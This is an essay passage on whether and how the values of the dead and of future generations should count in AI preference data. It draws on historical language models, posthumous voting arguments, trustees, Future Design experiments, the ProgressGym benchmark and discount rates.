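Some researchers train language models only on text from before a chosen date. One reason is forecasting, because a model that has read later news may only seem to predict events it has memorised. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of such models, including one with a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Levine and colleagues also want to test whether a model can make discoveries that came after its cutoff. Most of the larger historical models use English, but *Wieszcz-XIX* introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one for Classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840.

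These models might seem to let us ask the dead about their values. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in Britain and the United States talk to either talkie, the model Levine and colleagues trained on text from before 1931, or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Participants also predicted how their model would complete sentences about moral questions, including one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support her.

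At the start, both groups thought that people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. After using talkie, one group lowered its rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. The group that used GPT-5.5 lowered its rating only from 5.54 to 5.39.

Talkie's answers evidently made the past look worse than people had expected. But Yakura and colleagues say the answers do not establish what people in 1930 believed. They chose 12 questions from about 420 candidates and used one answer per model for each question, so this selection may have affected the contrast between the models' answers. A person who disapproved of married women working might also have valued kindness as much as anyone does now.

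Modern values can get into these models too. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers during training, and accept that this made its behaviour less true to its period. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by taking their model's training answers from old documents. Even so, the model produced an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and they traced that answer to a publication that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. They warn that leaked values would be harder to detect than leaked facts.

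Even a perfect cutoff would not produce a single view of the past, because people disagreed then too. *Chronologic*, a test of how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930, includes a question about Thomas Macaulay's role in bringing Western education to India. An official report of 1882 gave Macaulay much of the credit. The Indian historian Baman Das Basu replied in 1922 that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. A model trained mostly on official reports would give the government's answer and present it as the view of the time.

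Underwood and colleagues found that models trained only on old text were best at assigning high probabilities to genuine answers from the period. Commercial models were better at writing their own answers, but none of the models was fully persuasive. A developer who wanted to know what Basu's contemporaries valued would still have to read what they wrote.

### Whether the dead should have a say

Evidence from the dead gives them no authority over anyone. Bengtson (2020), in *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle*, argues that people who accept the all-affected principle should give the dead a say as well:

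1. If the all-affected principle is correct, and people can be harmed or legally affected after death, democratic decisions should include the dead.
2. The all-affected principle is correct.
3. People can be harmed or legally affected after death.
4. Democratic decisions should therefore include the dead.

Bengtson suggests that a person could write in her will how she would vote and which issues matter most to her, and a trustee could vote on her behalf. A milder option would give a third of legislators the power to delay a bill, or demand a referendum on it, if it seriously conflicted with the interests or wishes of the dead.

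The most obvious objection is to the third premise. *The vulnerability of the dead* presents it as common sense that if death is the end of a person, nobody remains to be harmed. A common reply is that the harm belongs to the person who was once alive. Suppose a woman spends 30 years protecting a wood, and the council fells it a week after she dies. Her life's main project has failed, though she never knew it. On this view, the felling makes her life go worse even if she no longer exists when it happens. Obiter Dicta's *The Voting Dead* also argues that a state's actions can affect the well-being of the dead, and concludes that they should have the vote.

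Someone who thinks a life can go worse only through what the person experiences will reject this reply. Bengtson's third premise gives them another way to argue that the dead have a claim to a say, since it requires only that the dead can be legally affected. Steve Jobs, for example, received 141 patents after his death. But he could not use these patents or be disappointed by losing them. Unless he still had interests that the patents could serve, it is hard to see why they would give him such a claim.

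The dead also cannot learn. A woman who opposed nuclear power in her 1990 will might have changed her mind after seeing later evidence about the climate. Bengtson answers the related worry that the dead cannot take part at all by giving the example of someone who casts a postal vote and dies a week before the election. But that voter answered the question on the ballot paper, while a trustee following the woman's will 40 years later would have to guess how her instructions applied to choices she had never heard of.

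Margo's advance directive raised a similar problem, but doctors also had to consider that she was enjoying her life. A dead woman has no present happiness to weigh against her earlier wishes, and any burden from following them falls on other people.

These problems could grow with every generation. Suppose a country has 40 million living voters, and 400,000 voters die each year, leaving voting instructions that never expire. If 60 per cent of the living support a reform and 80 per cent of the dead opposed it, the reform will pass at first. After 40 years there will be 16 million dead voters, and the reform will lose by 28.8 million votes to 27.2 million. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen point out that some people might leave instructions never to vote for a woman or a black candidate.

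Supporters could reduce this danger by making instructions expire, or by giving the dead influence only over matters in which they still have something at stake. The second limit would exclude most of the dead from decisions about next year's bus fares, for example. The milder proposal would reduce the danger further, because the living would still cast all the votes. But it gives the dead much less than an equal say, and someone alive would have to decide which of their wishes a bill seriously threatened.

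Bengtson does not ultimately accept the all-affected principle. Anyone who accepts the argument's third premise but is sure that the dead should have no say has a reason to reject the principle.

### How long a will can bind the living

Wills are Bengtson's best evidence that the living already represent the dead. But the law limits wills, even though they mostly concern the writer's own property. In England and Wales, a court can give part of an estate to close relatives or dependants if the will did not make reasonable provision for them.

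The law also limits how far into the future a person can control property. Under the traditional English rule, a gift to someone in the future had to take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of a person who was alive when the arrangement began. For most new trusts in England and Wales, the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 replaced this with a fixed period of 125 years. Several American states have abolished the limit for many trusts. Charitable trusts can last indefinitely, but the authorities can redirect their money if the original purpose has become impossible or no longer makes sense.

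These rules suggest that people can respect the wishes of the dead without obeying them for ever. They give less support to posthumous voting, because a will distributes the dead person's own property, whereas a vote helps decide how everyone is governed.

A developer could borrow the idea of an expiry date for stored ratings, but if the ratings serve only as evidence, the rater's death would be the wrong reason to discard them. A living person's rating from 15 years ago may be more out of date than one from somebody who died last week.

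### Evidence about values or instructions to follow

The same document can serve as both evidence and instruction. Göttlich and colleagues describe a project by Cummins and Noble that extracted religious language from British wills written between 1300 and 1850 to measure how sincere people's faith was. An executor had to read such a will to find out who should get the house, but the researchers could use it as evidence of belief without carrying out its instructions.

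Old records are especially useful for separating lasting values from recent fashions. If Roman epitaphs, Victorian letters and modern conversations all show parents grieving for their children, a developer has good reason to think this concern does not depend on one culture. The developer can conclude this without granting the Romans any authority. But a lasting value can still be wrong. Many of the same sources assume that wives should obey their husbands, and wives left fewer of the records.

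A developer who uses the dead as evidence can discard a source once better evidence is available. If the developer wants to satisfy the wishes of the dead, an instruction still counts even if it is unusual, and following it may mean giving up useful evidence. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, but Brod published them instead. A developer who trains a model on *The Trial* can learn something about how Kafka saw authority only because Brod ignored his request.

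## Future generations

Researchers cannot survey people who have not yet been born, observe their choices or scan their brains. Unlike the dead, these people have left no wills, buildings or manuscripts to study. Baum suggests that the only option may be a proxy. Researchers could check carers' answers by comparing them with those of people with dementia, but nobody can check a proxy's answers against those of a person born in 2150 until long after a developer has used them.

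Suppose a town council asks an AI system whether to drain a marsh and build 2,000 homes on it. The town is short of housing now, but the marsh soaks up floodwater, and without it the town will probably flood more often after about 2100. Annotators comparing two answers to the council's question might need housing themselves, and most of them will be dead by 2100.

### A system that shapes the people it consults

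What future people want also depends partly on what AI systems do now. If the system recommends building the homes, the people who grow up in them may like living in a busy town, and if it recommends keeping the marsh, the people who grow up beside it may love the birds. The system could correctly forecast approval in both cases, so the forecast gives it no reason to prefer either option. The case of the boy whose parents made him practise the piano is similar, except that he existed whatever they decided, while the system's recommendation may affect who is born.

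An AI system might also determine which people come to exist. Baum imagines a superintelligent system that runs the world by humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, and asks what would happen to posthumans, people whom technology has changed so much that they are no longer human. Most humans may prefer to stay as they are, and in one poll a majority of Americans opposed a range of enhancement technologies. If only humans have standing, posthumans may therefore never exist. Giving posthumans standing too would require the system to weigh their wish to exist against humans' wish to stay human. The designers cannot avoid this choice by consulting everyone who will ever live, because the system's decisions affect who will live.

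### Whether anyone can affect distant generations

The all-affected principle seems impossible to satisfy, because political decisions seem to affect future people, who cannot take part in them. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, defends the principle by denying that ordinary political decisions affect people who live several generations later.

Tännsjö's defence relies on the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit explored. Who is born depends on who meets whom and when they conceive, and a large policy gradually changes both. Parfit thought it plausible that after three centuries, nobody in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. Suppose the town drains the marsh and a flood ruins a man's house in 2330. He cannot complain that he would have been better off with the marsh, because he would not have existed if the town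 had kept it. The people who would have lived there instead never exist, so Tännsjö thinks the decision does not affect them either. A few people might be born whatever the council decides, but they probably live too far away for the decision to matter to them.

Tännsjö believes that careless disposal of nuclear waste is wrong even if it leaves no particular person worse off. Since the wrong does not consist in ignoring anyone's interests, he rejects votes for future people as the remedy. He thinks the living should instead vote on what is morally right.

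The argument is strong for decisions made long before someone's birth, but an AI system could keep making decisions after it. If a system trained in 2026 were still running in 2160 and denied the girl a hospital bed, it would make her worse off in the ordinary sense, because by then she would exist either way. Tännsjö allows for some exceptions, such as someone who hides a can of poisoned food and thereby harms the stranger who eats it generations later. He considers such cases of little relevance to politics, but a bad rule in a long-lived AI system could similarly harm people born long after it was set.

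Even people who think present decisions affect future people need not support giving future people votes. Gillerke argues in *Establishing Intergenerational Boundaries* that the all-affected and all-subjected principles support only weak forms of representation. On this view, the living should hear arguments on behalf of future people and take their interests into account, but the principles do not justify voting rights or vetoes.

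### Representing interests and predicting preferences

Anyone who speaks for the girl has to decide whether to represent her interests, which requires a view about what is good for her, or to predict what she would choose. Both approaches would favour a dry house, but they could differ if the marsh's birds die out before she is born. She may not miss a song she has never heard, in which case an accurate forecast would be that she does not mind, but someone representing her interests could still argue that she has lost something.

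Some interests are also much easier to predict than others. A Victorian engineer could have been confident that people in 2026 would need clean water, but could not have guessed what they would want from a phone. A developer that wants to protect the girl from floods therefore needs to know far less about her than one that wants its chatbot to share her values.

### Appointed trustees

The most familiar substitute is a trustee. The developer would appoint someone, define the job (such as protecting people born after 2050 from serious harm) and give them the evidence about floods. The trustee would then compare the two answers to the council and choose one. The developer would have to say in advance whether that choice would be binding or would count as only one piece of evidence.

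Governments and courts offer some models for representing future people. According to Saijo's *Future design* (2025), the job of Wales's Commissioner for Future Generations is to represent unborn citizens in present policy decisions. In *Equitable Assignment of Standing for Intergenerational and International Environmental Policies*, Viscusi and Schoonover propose that American courts admit an appointed representative of future interests in cases about long-term environmental harm. They point to existing limits on property rights, such as the doctrine of waste, which restrains people who hold land temporarily from ruining it for the next holder.

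In 2004, a US appeals court rejected radiation standards for a nuclear waste store because they covered only 10,000 years. The National Academy of Sciences had found no basis for that limit. The court could assume that radiation would still harm people in the year 12,000, so it did not need to know what they would value.

Tännsjö objects that these trustees do not really represent anyone, since future people cannot hold them responsible. A baby cannot dismiss a guardian either, but doctors and relatives can see whether the baby is thriving. If a trustee for people living in 2150 does a bad job, the evidence may not appear until everyone involved has died. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, argues that representation of future generations is likely to remain inadequate.

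### Asking the living to speak as future people

In Future Design, which began in Japan in the early 2010s, living people imagine that they belong to a later generation. Kobayashi explains in *The Challenges Ahead for “Future Design” Studies* that participants should picture a desirable future from that generation's point of view rather than forecast one from their own.

In the first experiment, researchers put Japanese students into groups of three and arranged the groups in chains, with each group standing for a generation. The first group in a chain could share 3,600 yen by choosing option A or 2,700 yen by choosing option B. Choosing A reduced both options by 900 yen for the next group, while choosing B left them unchanged. Every group would get 2,700 yen if they all chose B, but the fourth would get only 900 yen if they all chose A.

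In some chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of later groups, but was still paid from her own group's money. Saijo reports that B was chosen by 28 per cent of the 25 groups without such a member and 60 per cent of the 35 groups with one. With so few groups, these figures are fairly rough. Of the 33 people in this role whose final opinions the researchers could classify, 10 still preferred A.

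The same design had no effect in Dhaka, where groups chose B about 30 per cent of the time either way. The researchers then had all three members imagine they were the next generation and say what they would want the present one to choose. The members then returned to their own role and chose again. If the two choices differed, the group decided between them by majority vote. This raised the share choosing B to over 80 per cent. Other ideas have failed in the laboratory, including Demeny voting, in which parents cast extra votes for their children, and the "veil of ignorance", in which people choose without knowing their own position.

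These experiments provide good evidence that playing a role can make people more generous, but little evidence about whether it makes them better informed. The students already knew that later groups would want more money, whereas residents who imagine living beside the marsh in 2100 don't know what people then will want.

The town of Yahaba shows the difficulty. In 2015 it spent six months preparing a vision for 2060. Some citizens spoke for the present, while others wore festival coats to help them imagine they had travelled to 2060 without ageing. The present-day groups worried about problems such as a shortage of nursing homes. The imagined future residents proposed turning a local mountain into a nature park dedicated to Kenji Miyazawa, an author the mountain had inspired. This was more imaginative, but it shows what some people admired in 2015, and readers in 2060 may not care for Miyazawa.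 The same citizens later proposed higher water charges, which the town introduced. That is more impressive, because they were offering to pay more for something their successors will almost certainly need.

Saijo says that Future Design aims to change people's preferences, whereas economists who design decision procedures usually take preferences as given. A developer that trained a reward model on the participants' choices would therefore be learning from living people after an exercise meant to make them care more about the future. The exercise might improve a vote on what is morally right, the kind of vote Tännsjö wants, but the choices would not measure what anyone in 2100 prefers. The method has also spread beyond Japan, and *Giving Voice to the Future Generations* (Mielewczyk, 2025) describes its use in the Polish debate about the green transition.

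### Forecasts from past moral change

A developer could instead look for a pattern in how values have changed and project it forward. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests for this. They worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences will reinforce today's moral mistakes.

They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train two language models for each century from the 13th to the 21st, 18 in all. These models stand in for the people of their time. A long questionnaire turns each model's answers into scores on 19 aspects of morality and outlook. An algorithm then works through the centuries in order, learning from each model's preferences between pairs of answers, and takes three tests:

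- *Follow* measures how close the algorithm's values stay to those of the current century.
- *Predict* gives more credit for resembling later centuries.
- *Coevolve* also trains the stand-ins for humans on the AI's answers, and checks whether their values still develop as they did historically.

The simplest algorithm uses the current century's values, while others extrapolate from the trend across centuries. For example, if the 18th-century model prefers answer X to answer Y (scored −1) and the 19th-century model prefers Y (scored +1), a straight line through the two scores gives +3 for the next century, so the algorithm trains on three copies of the preference for Y. A more complex version fits a curve to three centuries and extrapolates two centuries ahead.

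The table gives the best *Predict* score for each approach, out of a maximum of 45. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one of the newer methods that skip the reward model.

| Approach | With RLHF | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt current values | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Extend a straight line | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Extend a curve | 29.5 | 30.1 |

Extrapolation helped with RLHF, but adopting current values with DPO scored highest. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. One possible reason is that the models for different centuries gave similar answers to some basic moral questions. Those values may be stable, but every model began as Meta's Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and Qiu and colleagues found signs that their models captured historical change poorly. Models trained only on old text, such as talkie, might make better stand-ins.

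Better models would not solve every problem. The text is almost entirely in English, and there is only one human history to learn from. Trends can also reverse. In Qiu and colleagues' data, religion peaks in the 16th century and falls sharply after the 17th, so anyone extending the earlier rise would have predicted an ever more devout Europe. Extrapolation also cannot easily produce a moral idea that nobody has had yet. And *Predict* rewards resemblance to later centuries whether or not their values were better, so an algorithm would have scored well by predicting more cruelty if a century had become crueller.

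*Coevolve* comes closest to addressing the problem of a system that shapes the people it consults. The methods that completed it all scored between 36.5 and 39.0 out of 45, so it barely distinguished them. It also relies on a record of how values developed before AI existed. For the 22nd century, nobody will be able to compare how values developed with a record of how they would have developed without AI.

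### How a discount rate decides who counts

A cost-benefit analysis can include everyone born in the next thousand years and still give most of them almost no influence. Economists usually multiply a future benefit by a weight that shrinks with time:

weight = exp(−discount rate × years)

| Discount rate | Weight of a benefit in 100 years | People in 100 years who count as much as one person now |
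|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 3% | 0.05 | 20 |
| 7% | 0.0009 | 1,100 |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, preventing £1 million of flood damage in 100 years is worth about £50,000 today. An analyst who raised the rate from 1 to 3 per cent would cut these future residents' influence by almost nine tenths, even though they would all still have standing. Viscusi and Schoonover want agencies to count future populations with no time limit, but acknowledge that benefits in the very distant future may hardly affect the total.

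The best defence of discounting is that money can grow. If the town invested £50,000 at 3 per cent, it would have about £1 million in 100 years to repair the damage. This is a good reason to compare the marsh with other investments, but the residents benefit only if somebody makes the investment and leaves it alone for a century. The argument is also weak for harms that money cannot repair, such as a death.

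Long, Zerbe and Davis, in *The Social Discount Rate as a Function of Individuals' Time Preferences*, show how the analysis of a policy changes when future citizens have standing. If only living people have standing, the analyst adds up what each of them would pay for the policy's effects, discounting effects within each person's lifetime at that person's own rate. The total can include what they would pay today for effects after their death. Future residents then matter only as far as living people care about them.

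If future citizens count as well, the analyst adds what each would pay, discounted to their birth at their own rate and then to the present at the return on capital. Suppose keeping the marsh would save 10,000 people £10,000 each in 100 years, when they will all be 40. With a personal rate of 1 per cent, each person's £10,000 is worth £6,703 at birth. With a 5 per cent return on capital over the 60 years before that, it is worth £334 today, so discounting reduces the total from £100 million to £3.3 million. If keeping the marsh costs £3 million and the living would pay £1 million for their descendants' sake, the plan passes only if future citizens have standing too.

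Long and colleagues even include what future citizens would pay for things that happen before they are born. They argue that if people alive now can value the survival of polar bears after their own death, someone born later can value the number of bears ten years from now. They admit that this would be nearly impossible to measure.

It also matters whose patience is used. Long and colleagues imagine ten people with discount rates of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 per cent. Their average rate, 5.5 per cent, would give a benefit in 100 years a weight of 0.004. Averaging the weights that each person would give the benefit produces 0.058, about 14 times as much, and the most patient person accounts for 63 per cent of it. If each had to pay an equal share of what the benefit was worth to the group, only the two most patient would vote for it.

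An AI system could try to learn the discount rate from people's behaviour, but the estimates in the review that Baum cites ranged from minus 6 per cent to infinity. At the lowest rate, a benefit in 100 years would count about 400 times as much as one today, and at the highest it would count for nothing. At the median rate of 24 per cent, it would count less than one ten-billionth as much. Many of the studies probably also measured other things, such as doubts about whether the researchers would pay. According to the review, the true rates might be much lower, possibly zero. A developer that fitted a discount rate to ordinary choices could therefore exclude the girl born in 2150 because some students doubted that they would be paid.

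### One vote each or a fixed share

Giving every future person one vote avoids discounting. If births continued at about 130 million a year for the next 1,000 years, 130 billion people would follow the 8 billion alive now, and their trustees would hold 94 per cent of the votes. Baum notes that the Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years, so the imbalance could be far greater.

Future people's interests may be that large in total, but all 130 billion votes would represent one trustee's guess. People still to be born would also outnumber each new generation, so the living could never outvote the trustees.

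The number of votes would also depend on the decision. In an example from Tännsjö, policy A leads to 10 billion very happy people, and policy B leads to 11 billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If only the people who will exist have representatives, those representatives will be content with either policy. If everyone who might exist has a representative, B wins by 11 billion votes to 10 billion.

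Weighting the votes by how much each person stands to gain would reverse this result. If each life under A is worth 80 units and each life under B is worth 1, A wins by 800 billion to 11 billion. But a trillion lives worth 1 unit each would beat A, which is a version of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö accepts that conclusion but expects many people to reject it, and thinks the exercise stretches the idea of representation too far.

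Giving future generations a fixed share of the weight in preference data would protect the living. Some political theorists have proposed reserving seats in legislatures for representatives of the future, and an AI developer could do the same with part of its preference data. If trustees for future generations held 10 per cent of the votes and voted together, they would win whenever more than 44 per cent of the living agreed with them. With 30 per cent of the votes, they would need only 29 per cent of the living.

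The number of future people doesn't explain why the share should be 10 per cent rather than 30. A developer could choose a share large enough to correct for living people's neglect of the future, but would first have to know how much weight the future deserves. The economist Stephen Marglin, whom Baum quotes, took it as axiomatic in 1963 that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members, which would make the right share zero.

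A trustee with no votes might still have some influence. In a version of the Future Design game in Nepal, 64 per cent of participants chose the sustainable option when their reasons stayed private, compared with 85 per cent when the researchers published the reasons and kept them for later generations. A developer could copy this by letting a trustee demand a written explanation whenever a system's rules put later generations at risk.
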